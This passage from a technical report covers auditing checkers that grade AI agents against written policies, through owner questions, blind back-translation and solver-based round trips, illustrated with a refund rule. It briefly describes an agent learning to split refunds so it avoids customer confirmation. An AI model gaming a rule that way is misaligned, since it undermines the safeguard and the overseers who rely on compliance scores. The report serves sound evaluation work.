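Allaham and colleagues found the biggest losses in the postconditions. With Sonnet 4.6 in every role and up to ten questions, 19 fewer postconditions passed one of the two tests of meaning and 15 fewer passed the other. This was partly because fewer results compiled, 145 instead of 162. Among those that compiled, the share that were correct rose slightly, from 70% to 73%. The fuller descriptions probably contained useful information, but they also gave the formalizer more to express and more chances to make mistakes. In the refund checker, too, most of what the owner might add about confirmations would go into the postcondition.

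### Who should answer

The simulated developer was an ideal source of answers because it could see the reference solution. In a real organization, several people could answer, and they may disagree. Nair and Anish give the example of a requirement for "real-time" server performance data. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, a software engineer might think of milliseconds, and a manager might accept daily figures. Likewise, someone who handles complaints might say one "yes" is enough for two refunds, while someone in finance might want a separate confirmation for each.

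Even people with the same training interpret requirements differently. In the ClarifySTL study, two people's answers about the same requirement led to matching formulas in 87.2% of comparisons. Some of the mismatches may have come from the model that wrote the formulas, but all ten participants were specialists reading single sentences. The sentences came from a benchmark rather than the participants' own policies, so the study measures how often informed readers agree, not whether the system recovers what an author meant. None of the experiments described here put questions to a person responsible for an operating policy.

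Questions about unclear wording should go to the person with the authority to change the policy. Expertise alone is not enough, because answering often means deciding what the rule should be. Neither the engineer who maintains the checker nor a language model should answer for the owner. If the rule comes from a law or a contract, the company may have no power to choose an interpretation, and its lawyers should answer the question.

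It is just as important not to ask the owner questions that the policy already answers. For example, an auditor who reads the policy correctly can tell whether an eligibility check on a different order counts. Owners who get many questions with obvious answers will soon stop reading each one carefully.

### How many questions are worth asking

The experiments suggest that a few questions per rule can be enough. ClarifySTL needed 3.7 rounds per requirement on average. In the Verina study, the questioning model asked about 2.6 questions when limited to three and about seven when limited to ten. The extra questions brought no overall gain with any formalizer. This comparison is loose because each run produced a new conversation, but it gives little reason to plan long interviews.

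The number of unclear rules matters more. He and colleagues wrote 57 specifications for the airline and retail policies in tau2-bench. If the share of unclear rules were the same as among the dialysis requirements, about 11 would need questions. If it were as high as the share of disagreement on Virginia's driving laws, about 43 would. At two to four questions each, the owner would face roughly 20 to 170 questions. Twenty would take about an hour, but 170 would be enough that someone should choose which ones to ask.

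A good way to choose questions is to run the competing candidates on trajectories the shop has already collected. If the two readings of the $200 limit give different verdicts in 40 of 1,000 conversations, and the two readings of "confirmation" differ in three, the question about the limit should come first. Rare cases still matter if developers will use the checker for training, because an agent may learn that splitting refunds avoids the need for confirmation and start doing it often. Questions about large losses or harm to customers should also go to the owner, however rare the case.

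### When the owner does not know

Owners often can't answer right away because they didn't think of the case when they wrote the policy. A concrete trajectory can help them decide. If the owner says "it depends", the auditor can ask what it depends on, and the reply may be a condition that the policy should have included. For example, one confirmation might be enough for two refunds on the same day but not for refunds a week apart.

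Sometimes the owner's decision has to wait, and the checker should not then treat either reading as settled. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in a system that writes checkers for agent tasks. When no available evidence can show whether the agent met a requirement, the system marks the requirement as unchecked instead of inventing a criterion. An auditor can similarly mark the trajectories affected by an undecided reading and leave them out of training.

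It is better for a compliance report to show the range. Suppose 200 trajectories contain refunds above $200. Of these, 176 satisfy the rule on either reading of "confirmation", 12 violate it on either reading, and the result for the other 12 depends on whether one "yes" covers two refunds. Compliance is then between 88% and 94%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the owner has a good reason to decide between the readings. If the shop needs a single figure immediately, the owner can choose a temporary reading, which the report should state.

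### Putting the answers into the policy

Once the owner has decided, the policy text needs to change along with the checker, because the agent works from the text. If the wording is still "a refund of more than $200" while the checker adds up all refunds on an order, an agent that follows a reasonable reading will fail under a rule it was never shown. The score then partly measures whether the agent guessed the owner's answer.

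Coding benchmarks can contain many unfair checks. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, model-written checkers also erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Rules that appear only in the checker add to this problem. If developers train an agent with such a checker, the agent can learn the hidden rule only from its penalties, and people who read the policy won't know the rule exists.

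A sensible agent may not need every detail spelled out. A good employee, for example, would understand that splitting a $300 refund to avoid asking the customer defeats the purpose of the rule. A developer may want to test for this kind of judgement, but it should be scored separately, because a compliance rate should measure how often the agent followed the written policy. Adding the owner's answers could also make policies long and hard to follow. The auditor can limit this by adding only the answers that change verdicts, and by replacing unclear phrases where possible instead of attaching notes to them.

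Suppose the owner of the refund policy wants the limit to apply to the total per order, and is happy for one answer to cover several refunds as long as the agent has named them. The rule could then read:

> If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order in this conversation above $200, the agent must first check that the order is eligible and get the customer to confirm that refund. One answer from the customer can confirm several refunds if the agent has named the order and amount of each.

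The agent's instructions, the staff handbook and the checker should all use this version. The new checker needs a fresh audit because the earlier one was translated from a different sentence. Even with clearer wording, a checker can still apply the rule incorrectly. Suppose a customer agrees to a $150 refund on order 17, and the agent issues it and then refunds another $150 on the same order without asking. The second refund needs its own confirmation because it takes the total to $300. But a checker that searches for an earlier "yes" to a $150 refund on order 17 will find the customer's "yes" to the first refund and pass the trajectory.

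## Translating the checker back into English without sight of the policy

Once the owner has settled the wording, the auditor has to find out what the checker enforces. Many policy owners can't read a temporal formula or a page of Python, and people who can may still see the rule they expect. A *back-translation* is an English description of what a checker enforces, which they can compare with the policy. It is *blind* if its writer worked from the checker alone and had not seen the policy.

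### Describing first, comparing second

The procedure has two steps, usually two separate calls to a language model. In the first, a describer reads the checker and writes down what it enforces. In the second, a judge decides whether that description and the policy require the same thing, and names any difference. The policy's owner can also act as judge, since both texts are in English.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the requirement was for a function that removes the first element of an array. The formal contract, written in the programming language Dafny, required the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which is the array without its last element. The describer wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge then pointed out that the requirement was about the first. Dafny checks a program against its contract, so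 it would have accepted a program that removed the last element.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested an early form of this method. The researchers had GPT-4 describe the contracts of 60 textbook programs, then asked it in a separate call whether each description matched the original description. GPT-4 accepted all 60 correct contracts, but when the researchers weakened the contracts, a single attempt caught 24 of 60. They attribute the misses to the comparison step, where GPT-4 often failed to notice that one text omitted information found in the other. (The system also runs five other checks, and no faulty program passed all six.) Repeating the check ten times, and passing a contract if any attempt succeeded, reduced the number caught to 13. An auditor should therefore not rerun the comparison until the judge agrees.

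Naming the difference matters if a model will repair the checker. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) compared specific corrections with a bare instruction to try again. A strong model reached the right formula in 99.5% of cases with specific corrections and 89.9% without them. A much smaller model reached it in 76% of cases with corrections and 50% without them.

### A literal description and a smooth one

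The first draft of the refund checker is a good trial for this method, because its two errors are already known. The policy was: "Before issuing a refund of more than $200, the agent must check that the order is eligible and get the customer's confirmation." A literal description of the draft would be:

> Whenever the agent issues a refund of more than 200, there must be some earlier eligibility check, on any order and with any result, and some earlier message in which the customer says yes.

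In the back-translation, "on any order" conflicts with the policy's "the order", and "with any result" conflicts with "check that the order is eligible". A judge can notice either error without knowing logic.

A describer who aims for good prose might instead write:

> The agent may refund more than $200 only after an eligibility check and with the customer's confirmation.

This version is shorter, more pleasant to read and not exactly false, but it hides both errors. "After an eligibility check" leaves out which order the agent checked and what the tool returned, and a judge who has just read the policy will fill in the right answers. The same description would fit the repaired checker equally well. This suggests that a description needs more detail if it would also fit a stricter or looser version of the checker.

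The smooth version also adds a dollar sign, although the code contains only the number 200, which could be in cents. The describer should give the number as written and state a unit only if the code or the tool's documentation specifies one.

Even the literal description does not show whether two $150 refunds count as a refund of more than $200. It repeats the policy's phrase, which has two readings, so the judge rates the two a perfect match. Back-translation can find a checker that departs from clear wording, but it is poor at finding unclear wording, so the questions to the owner should come first.

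### Templates and models as describers

A program can describe a temporal formula with fixed templates. It parses the formula into a tree, then replaces each part with a set phrase:

| Part of the formula | Phrase |
|---|---|
| **G** A | at every point in the trajectory, A |
| ∀o A | for every order o, A |
| A → B | if A, then B |
| **O** A | at some earlier point, A |
| ∃p A | for some order p, which may be any order, A |

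With similar phrases for amounts and results, the draft's eligibility condition becomes "at some earlier point, for some order p, which may be any order, and some result v, which may be any result, the agent checked p and the tool returned v". This wording is awkward but complete. The template contains no information about what a sensible refund rule looks like, so it can't silently improve the draft's rule.

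Ye and Yin's system for signal temporal logic translates formulas into English using both a parse tree and a prompted model. The translation is meant to keep every condition, number, time interval and level of nesting. The user accepts it or corrects it in English, and the system revises the formula after each correction, for up to ten rounds. When a panel of three models compared such translations with the requirements, its verdicts matched the experts' in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%). Two single models that compared requirements directly with formulas matched the experts in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases. These models judged a different set of 500 cases, and their mistakes couldn't be outvoted by a panel, so part of the gap may not be due to the translations. They did worst on nested requirements, in which one timed condition sits inside another.

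The ClarifySTL formula that was still wrong after two good clarifying questions also had a nesting error. A literal translation of it would be: "If *x₁* exceeds 0.2 at some moment between 10 and 150 seconds from the start, then *x₂* is below 0.5 throughout the first 30 seconds from the start." The user had asked for the 30 seconds to be counted from the crossing, and for *x₂* to fall by 0.5. Both mistakes are much easier to see in the translation than in the formula.

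A renderer can itself be wrong. In one of Ye and Yin's cases, a battery had to charge whenever solar generation was greater than household demand. The first formula was correct, but the system rendered "greater than" as "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the translator produced the same correct formula again, and this repeated for all ten rounds. In a pure template system, such a mistake would affect every checker that contains a ">", including the refund limit, but a developer could find it with one test and fix it permanently.

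The panel's one wrong acceptance came from a rendering that left the grouping of "and" and "or" unclear. Policies have the same problem, as in "The customer confirms and the order is eligible or a manager approves", which may or may not let a manager's approval replace the customer's confirmation. A template can avoid the ambiguity by printing the conditions as an indented list.

Templates work only for a fixed formal language, but much of the draft refund checker is ordinary Python, with a loop and a helper function. A model can describe any code, but it may drop a condition, add one, or smooth the wording, and the result may differ each time. The instructions affect how closely the description follows the code. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tells one of its describers to put faithfulness to the formula ahead of fluency. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*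 (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) asks for every detail but also for fluent, ordinary phrasing.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a candidate assertion about a Java list compared two elements in a way that fails when an element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. The fluent description left this out, saying only that one element would "equal" the other, and the judge gave it a perfect score. For a policy checker, it is safer to make the describer answer fixed questions about each condition: which order, which result, how much earlier, and whether it must hold once or for every refund.

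### Why the describer should not see the policy

A describer that has seen the policy tends to describe what the checker is supposed to do, which can hide errors from the judge. For example, if the policy says the agent must check "that the order is eligible", the describer will tend to say that `check_eligibility` does this, even when the code does something else. Withholding the policy is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

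Amster and colleagues measured the effect by showing their describer the requirement. The system then caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty formalizations and accepted the correct ones at least as often as before. One would expect this if the describer had started to repeat the requirement.

A describer that hasn't been shown the policy can still learn about it from the checker. The draft refund checker contains the comment "an earlier check and an earlier 'yes'", a fluent description of the faulty condition that the describer could copy. The auditor should remove comments and documentation and give the function a neutral name. Tool names have to stay, and the describer also needs the code of any helper function. Otherwise it can only repeat a name such as `customer_says_yes`.

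File names can leak information too. An earlier version of claimcheck included the name of each test case in its prompts, and those names recorded how the researchers had altered the formal text. The researchers discarded the results and reran everything. An auditor who names a file `refund_rule_repaired.py` makes the same mistake.

A describer that hasn't seen the policy can still be biased by the many refund policies in its training data. It may assume, for example, that an eligibility check concerns the order in question. Withholding the policy removes one source of bias, but literal instructions are still necessary to address the rest.

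### What claimcheck measured

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and its formal version. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from Sun and colleagues' textbook programs. The rest come from PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university mathematics competition, and are in three languages for computer-checked proofs: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

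The researchers made faulty pairs by negating a statement, changing a number, turning "for all" into "there exists", or weakening a contract. In some Dafny pairs, they altered the English instead. All 182 faulty Dafny contracts still pass Dafny's verification.

If only the faulty statements have been edited, a judge can score well by spotting odd-looking edits without understanding the statements. The researchers therefore added 1,029 controls by rewriting formal text without changing its meaning, for instance by adding "and true" or a double negation. Mutation testing calls such changes equivalent mutants. The researchers used Dafny and Lean to prove that each rewrite in those languages preserved the meaning, and for Isabelle and Rocq they relied on a general argument for each type of rewrite.

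The measure is *macro recall*, the average of the share of correct formalizations that the judge accepts and the share of faulty ones that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro recall is 50% regardless of how many correct formalizations the test contains.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The baseline gave Sonnet 4.6 the requirement and the formal text together in a single call. A second baseline added the hints that claimcheck's judge gets, which list harmless rewrites and the kinds of mismatch to look for.

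| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind description; judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind description; judge sees only English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call. It scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the call with the same hints, which is the fairer comparison.

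Two further experiments support the view that the description itself helps. In the first, the judge compared the requirement with the formal text alone, under otherwise the same instructions, and macro recall was 2.8 to 6.0 points lower than when it also saw the description. The second tested whether the hints gave away the answers, since they list the kinds of rewrite that the researchers used for the controls. Removing some of those kinds from the list changed the result by at most 0.8 points.

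### Fewer false alarms, more missed faults

Most of claimcheck's gain comes from accepting more correct formalizations. With Lean, it actually got worse at catching faulty ones: it rejected 88.4% of them, compared with 95.9% for the single call with hints. In numbers of statements, the reported rates work out roughly as follows:

| Lean statements | Single call with hints | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|
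| Correct statements rejected (of 631) | 186 | 80 |
| Faulty statements accepted (of 665) | 27 | 77 |

Claimcheck made fewer mistakes overall but let through nearly three times as many faults. Among the three proof languages, the researchers changed numbers and loosened or tightened inequalities only in Lean. A description can easily lose such details, which may explain why the share of faults caught fell with Lean. The share fell by at most 3.3 points with Isabelle and Rocq, and rose from 92.3% to 94.5% with Dafny.

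Missing a fault in a policy checker is much worse than raising a false alarm, but macro recall gives both mistakes the same weight. An auditor can clear up a false alarm by rereading one rule, whereas a faulty checker that passes the audit will be used to grade agents. For important rules, it makes sense to run the direct comparison as well and review every checker that either method rejects.

The same reasoning applies to showing the judge the formal text alongside the description. This lowered macro recall, the average of recall on correct and faulty statements, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. But in the three proof languages, the whole loss came from correct statements, whose acceptance rate fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points. Macro recall fell by less than half of that, so the judge must have caught slightly more of the faulty statements.

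How much back-translation adds also depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, using the version in which the judge also sees the formal text. With back-translation, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than in a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a plain single call, and with back-translation it scored within a point of its single call with hints in every language. That single call also beat the full claimcheck with Sonnet 4.6 in all four languages, so switching to a better judge helped more than adding a description.

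Today's best models are even stronger, so an auditor who uses one can expect back-translation to add little accuracy on short formal texts. It may still have some advantage, because the researchers didn't test Gemini as a judge that sees only English, the setup that worked best with Sonnet. Back-translation also gives the policy's owner a description to read as well as a verdict.

### A study in which back-translation lost

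Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had earlier made a similar comparison in *Mathesis* and found the opposite. In their test, models translated problems from China's university entrance exam into Lean, and people labelled the translations as right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, did all the describing and judging.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
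| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low. The meaning of the figures depends on what the researchers counted as a hit, which their paper defines inconsistently. In one passage, precision is the share of accepted translations that are right, so back-translation rejected half of the good ones. In another, low recall means that back-translation missed many faulty translations.

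The choice of measure could explain part of the disagreement with claimcheck. Suppose, under the first interpretation, that the test contained 200 right translations and 100 wrong ones. Direct comparison then accepted all the right ones and about 74 of the wrong ones, for a macro recall of 63%. Back-translation accepted 100 right ones and about eight wrong ones, for a macro recall of 71%, so it scores higher on macro recall but lower on F1. If the test had equal numbers of right and wrong translations, direct comparison would score higher on both measures.

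A weak judge is a less convincing explanation, because weak judges gained the most from back-translation in the claimcheck experiments. These included a newer DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched off.

The instructions probably matter more. A back-translation never repeats the original word for word, and a judge that treats every change of phrasing as a change of meaning will reject many good translations. Liu and colleagues saw this in an early version of their system. Amster and colleagues guarded against it by having their describer leave out structure that carries no meaning and by giving their judge the list of harmless rewrites. They also dropped an earlier instruction to be strict and flag a mismatch when in doubt.

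The two tests also differed in that Yu and colleagues used real model mistakes from translations of long exam problems, while nearly all the faults in claimcheck's test were single deliberate edits. A model-written policy checker is probably more like the exam translations.

*AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing mathematical research, uses both comparisons. Judges compare its Lean statements with reference versions and its English renderings with the original text.

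### Comparing clause by clause

The best method in Yu and colleagues' test split each problem into its premises and conclusions and had a model rate how well the formal text matched each one. It used no back-translation and reached an F1 of 0.92. A single major mismatch was enough to reject the whole translation. *FormalRx* (2026) reimplemented the method and got similar results. Splitting the text helps with the weakness that Sun and colleagues noticed in GPT-4, because a judge that has to match each clause is less likely to overlook a missing one.

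Liu and colleagues combine the two ideas in Monty, a system that translates English statements about Java methods into executable assertions. A model describes each candidate assertion in English, and a judge then checks whether every clause of the original appears in the description and every clause of the description has a basis in the original. The judge gives a score from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete match). The system averages eight such scores and drops candidates that average below 0.6.

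For the refund policy, looking for each policy clause in the description catches a checker that is too loose. If the description allows any result from the eligibility check, nothing in it matches the clause "that the order is eligible". Looking for each part of the description in the policy catches a checker that is too strict, such as one that requires the confirmation to come after the eligibility check when the policy doesn't specify that sequence.

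The measured benefit is small. Liu and colleagues report how often a right candidate scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Monty's clause-based method scored 0.659, direct comparison 0.622, and a simple back-translation without clauses 0.610. Monty's method also received background on the Java method being checked, and without it scored 0.618. At the 0.6 threshold, the judge kept 99.2% of the right candidates in the main test, and 88.1% of the candidates it kept were right. The model that wrote the candidates was right on its first attempt 85.3% of the time, so the judge can't have removed many wrong ones.

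One likely reason is that the judge is instructed to ignore fine-grained details and tolerate reasonable additions. This prevents false alarms about phrasing, but the judge might well treat the difference between checking "any order" and checking "that order" as a fine-grained detail. An auditor can keep matching in both directions but replace the general leniency with a specific list of differences to ignore, as claimcheck does.

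### Withholding translations that score badly

If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, someone has to set a cutoff. Wang and colleagues, whose system translates instructions into temporal logic, calculate the cutoff from translations whose correctness is already known. The system withholds any formula that scores worse than the cutoff.

A model describes the formula in English, and another rates from 0 to 100 how well the description matches the original in four respects: logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is one minus the average rating divided by 100, so a high score is bad. In one example, the instruction is that if `prop_1` holds then `prop_2` holds, and that "this scenario" must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The system produced the first of these formulas, and the benchmark's answer was the second:

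```
G[3,12] (prop_1 → prop_2)
G (prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2)
```

The describer correctly wrote that between 3 and 12 time units from now, `prop_2` must hold whenever `prop_1` does. The judge gave ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68:

```
1 − (95 + 70 + 40 + 68) / 400  =  1 − 0.6825  =  0.3175
```

The paper reports a score of 0.318, and the same calculation reproduces the scores in its accepted examples. The system withheld this formula, but the instruction is so unclear that the formula is a fair reading of it. A bad score here may therefore reflect bad wording as much as a bad translation. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in the benchmark that appear with conflicting answers.

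By default, the system averages this score with a second one, which measures how much five translations of the same instruction disagree. The two scores catch different errors. When all five translations agreed, 37.5% were still wrong, and the back-translation score could detect some of these errors.

To set the limit, the researchers score *n* translations that they know to be right or wrong. They choose the share α of all translations that may be both wrong and accepted, then take the highest limit for which

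```
(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1)  ≤  α
```

With 200 known translations and α at 10%, the limit may let through at most 19 wrong ones. The added 1 allows for the next translation, whose correctness nobody knows yet. If no limit satisfies the condition, the system withholds everything.

Wang and colleagues prove that under this rule, the chance that a new translation is both wrong and accepted is at most α. This guarantee is an average over many possible samples, so the chance can be higher for a particular sample. It also assumes that new instructions are of the same kind as the known ones. Most importantly, α limits wrong accepted translations as a share of *all* translations, so the error rate among accepted translations can be higher than α. With α at 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the signal temporal logic formulas from a translator that was wrong about 48% of the time.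 If wrong accepted formulas made up the full 10% of all translations, they would be about 29% of the accepted ones.

A direct judge could supply the score instead, and it did about as well in these tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the back-translation score separated right from wrong formulas at 0.634 in signal temporal logic, against 0.630 for direct comparison. Back-translation scored higher in a simpler temporal logic (0.693 against 0.651) and lower in a spatial one (0.871 against 0.892). Averaging the back-translation score with the disagreement score raised the results to 0.706, 0.712 and 0.920, respectively.

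Few companies could use the guarantee for policy checkers, because it requires a collection of similar rules with checkers that experts have already marked as right or wrong. With fewer than 19 marked checkers, no limit can meet an α of 5%. The scores are still useful for deciding which checkers to examine first.

### Longer checkers

Claimcheck's test used single contracts and single theorem statements, all of them short. Amster and colleagues name this as a limitation. The other experiments used single requirements or assertions. None of the experiments tested a long trajectory checker with loops, running totals and several helper functions.

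The owner's revised refund rule shows why length matters. The agent must now get the customer to confirm "that refund" whenever the refund takes the total refunded on an order above $200. Suppose the new checker looks for an earlier "yes" to a refund of the same amount on the same order. If the agent issues two $150 refunds on order 17, the customer's "yes" to the first also satisfies the condition for the second. A describer could report the checker's condition exactly, and a judge would probably still find that it matches the policy.

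Each line of the code is correct by itself, so a reader finds the error only by following the loop through two refunds and noticing that the checker never marks a "yes" as used. To find it, the auditor can have the describer cover each helper function separately and then say whether the checker as a whole lets one message or tool call satisfy the condition for more than one refund.

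## Formalizing the English a second time and comparing with a solver

After a blind back-translation, a model or the policy's owner still has to judge whether two English texts mean the same thing. A *round trip* replaces that judgement with a calculation. A model formalizes the rule, a second call describes the formula in English, and a third call formalizes that English without access to the policy or the original formula. A solver then compares the result, called the *round-trip formula*, with the original formula.

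In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this method on Texas statutes. If the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning. The method doesn't need a correct formal version to compare against, so it suits companies that have never had one for their policies.

### How a solver shows that two formulas agree

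The solver searches for a case that separates the two formulas, just as it does when an auditor needs a distinguishing trajectory to show the policy's owner. Here the useful result is often that none exists. Take two versions of a simple confirmation rule, where *a* is the amount of a refund:

```
A:  a > 200  →  confirmed
B:  confirmed  ∨  a ≤ 200
```

A and B are both false for an unconfirmed refund above $200 and true in every other case. The solver therefore reports that "A and B differ" is unsatisfiable, which proves them equivalent for every possible amount. If B used `a < 200` instead, the solver would return an unconfirmed refund of exactly $200, which A allows and B forbids.

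Rules about the order of events need a way to express time. Amrollahi and colleagues add a time argument to each fact that can change, so "at some earlier point" becomes "there is a time *s* before *t*". Their solver, Z3, answered every query in under a second.

The two formulas must also use the same predicates, because a solver treats predicates with different names as unrelated. If one formula contains `Check(o, eligible)` and the other `OrderIsEligible(o)`, the solver can make one true and the other false, and will report a difference. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore wrote part of a fixed list of predicates for each body of law by hand, extended it with a model, and included the list in every prompt.

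Their design rules for the list matter as much as having one. Each predicate should express a single concept, and its name should not include numerical limits. With a predicate called `properly_confirmed_large_refund`, the solver could not check the difficult part of the rule, as happened with `ego_aggressive_driving` in the Virginia traffic law.

Solvers also need background facts. Suppose one formula requires the result "eligible" and the other requires any result except "not eligible". The formulas are equivalent if the tool can return only those two results, but not if it can also return "unknown". Hall and Eiers ran round trips on medical-device requirements and gave their solver similar facts, for example that flow rates are never negative.

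In more expressive logics, a failed comparison may not mean that the formulas differ. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) compared translated mathematical statements with reference versions in Lean. Its program proved 174 of 322 equivalent, and the other 148 were either different or too hard for its limited proof search. An auditor should therefore distinguish a failure to prove two formulas equivalent from the discovery of a case where they differ.

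### Round trips on Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues used 150 Texas Transportation Code rules on matters such as passing, signalling and speed limits, and 77 Parks and Wildlife Code rules on matters such as hunting licences and protected species. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each performed every step of the round trip. On the first attempt, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the code.

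Agreement is much higher for simpler requirements. Hall and Eiers found agreement on all 64 of their dialysis requirements. For a pain-medication pump, they found agreement on 135 of 144 requirements at first and on the rest after one round of repair. Most of their safety requirements have the form "if this condition holds, the machine must do that". Statutes have more exceptions and nested conditions, and an operating policy probably falls between the two.

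When the formulas differ, the Texas system makes another model call to identify the first translation that changed the meaning and explain the change. The call includes the rule, the original formula, the English description and the round-trip formula. The system uses the explanation to repair only that translation, then redoes any later ones and runs the solver again. It makes up to three attempts.

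The researchers compared this with repairing a translation chosen at random and with starting the whole round trip again:

| Rules and model | No repair | Random translation | Start again | Diagnosed translation | Model calls per repaired rule (diagnosed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 7.2 |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 14.6 |
| Traffic, GPT with Claude diagnosing | 61.3% | | | 90.7% | 7.9 |
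| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 9.5 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 26.4 |
| Wildlife, GPT with Claude diagnosing | 67.1% | | | 94.7% | 6.1 |

With Claude, diagnosis clearly helped on the traffic rules. On the wildlife rules, it did slightly better than starting again, but this lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment twice. With GPT, starting again worked better than diagnosis on both sets of rules.

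GPT did badly because it blamed the original formalization in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Repairing that translation means redoing the other two, so the system was in effect starting again each time, with a diagnosis added. The prompt had instructed it to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. When the researchers had it consider all three together, it blamed the original formalization in only 9% and 16% of cases. But most of the blame then moved to the last translation, and the researchers reran only the diagnoses, not the repairs, so this may have replaced one bias with another. The better-supported solution is to have Claude make the diagnoses while GPT does everything else, which raised agreement and lowered the cost on both sets of rules.

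These gains overstate how much the checkers improved. Only the original formula would become the checker, so only repairs to that formula change the checker. Claude's diagnoses attributed the error to the original formalization in 25% of cases on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. The other repairs changed only the English or the round-trip formula, neither of which would be used for grading. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% therefore came from translating the same original formulas more carefully, without improving them.

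### Rules that resisted repair

For 26 rules, none of the three repair methods produced agreement. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring causes, all of which are common in company policies:

| Cause | A similar rule for the shop | How the formulas come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing vocabulary | "Refund the customer's original payment method" | The list has no predicate for payment methods, and each formalization uses a different substitute |
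| Compound conditions | "If the item arrived late or damaged and the customer has returned it, offer a refund" | One formula requires a return in every case, the other only for damaged items |
| Exceptions | "Get confirmation for refunds above $200 unless a manager has approved them" | The English turns the exception into a positive statement, and the round-trip formula requires confirmation only when a manager has approved |
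| Dependent thresholds | "Get confirmation above $200, or above $500 for members" | One of the formulas loses the link to membership and applies a single limit |

A missing predicate calls for a change to the vocabulary. The compound condition is ambiguous in the policy itself, so it should go to the owner.

Exceptions can be harder to handle when they appear elsewhere in the document. An, Bayless and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services tool that formalizes company policies in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They tried it on an airline's refund policy, which first says that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions. The formalization made the opening statement absolute, so it contradicted the rule that passengers who were denied boarding get a refund. A round trip that formalizes one rule at a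 time, as in the Texas study, would not catch this, because the opening statement on its own could come through with its meaning unchanged.

### Agreement on a wrong rule

The solver compares the original formula with one that a model produced by translating the original into English and back. It doesn't check either formula against the policy. If the original formula is wrong and both translations are perfect, the round-trip formula will be equivalent to it and equally wrong.

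The refund rule in its original wording shows how this happens. Suppose someone has corrected the draft checker so that the tool must return "eligible", but has not noticed that it accepts a check on any order:

```
G ∀o ∀a ( (Refund(o, a) ∧ a > 200)  →  (O ∃p Check(p, eligible)  ∧  O Yes) )
```

A model describes the formula as follows:

> Before any refund of more than 200, an eligibility check must have returned "eligible" and the customer must have said yes.

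The English doesn't say that the check must be for the same order. The next model adds nothing and writes:

```
G ∀x ∀m ( (Refund(x, m) ∧ m > 200)  →  (O Yes  ∧  O ∃y Check(y, eligible)) )
```

The two formulas use different letters and order the conditions differently, but the solver proves them equivalent. Both still let an agent check order 16 and refund $250 on order 17.

The outcome would be different if the last model used common sense and assumed that the check must concern the refunded order. The solver would then return the case with orders 16 and 17, and the auditor would find the error. The same vague English can also cause a false alarm, when the original formula is right but the round-trip formula loses the link to the order:

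| Original formula | English | Round-trip formula | Solver's result | What it means for the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order (wrong) | Doesn't say which order | Any order | Equivalent | The error passes |
| Any order (wrong) | Doesn't say which order | Same order | Different | The error comes to light by luck |
| Same order (right) | Doesn't say which order | Any order | Different | False alarm |
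| Same order (right) | "A check on that order" | Same order | Equivalent | Correct result |

If the description is literal and says "on any order", the outcome in the first row is almost certain. That description helps a reader who compares it with the policy, but nothing in it would lead the last model to correct an error. The round trip is therefore less likely to detect errors in the original formula when the translators are better.

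The round trip also doesn't detect ambiguity in the policy. If the original formula applies the $200 limit to each refund separately, an accurate round trip preserves that reading, even if the policy's owner meant the limit to apply to the total.

Shared vocabulary also makes it easier for the two formulas to agree. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that the English descriptions often repeated the predicate names word for word. The model that formalizes the English a second time can then copy those names into its formula without working out what the sentence requires.

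### Checking the results against human judgement

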